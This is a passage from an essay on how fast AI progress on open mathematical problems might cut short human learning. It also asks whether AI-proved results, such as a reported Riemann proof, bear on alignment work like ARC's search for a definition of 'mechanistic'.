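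Speed could also have done harm. If a 2026 model had been available in 2014, it might have passed the Benford test within hours, quite possibly with something as ugly as the first human solution. Garrabrant's group would then have had an answer without the months of failure in which they learned what was wrong with other approaches. In an open letter in September 2026, twenty-eight Fields medalists similarly warned that companies using open problems as benchmarks may close lines of inquiry before they produce new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter.

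Snider (2026) is more hopeful in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. He argues that an AI able to work through 175,000 Lean files on a problem beyond human reach, and trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised for weeks, might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network. A commenter replied that this helps only if a robust solution to alignment exists, and doubted that one does. Another weakness of the comparison is that Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so Claude did not have to decide what to prove.

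The old cases cannot show whether AI can also supply definitions, because current models were trained on accounts of how those cases ended. A model that seems to reinvent logical induction may be reproducing its training data. Open problems are a fairer test, and ARC has provided one by admitting that it cannot define "mechanistic". If a model proposes a definition that ARC's researchers adopt, and the definition lets them prove things they could not state before, AI will have ended the kind of stall that has lasted longest in this field.
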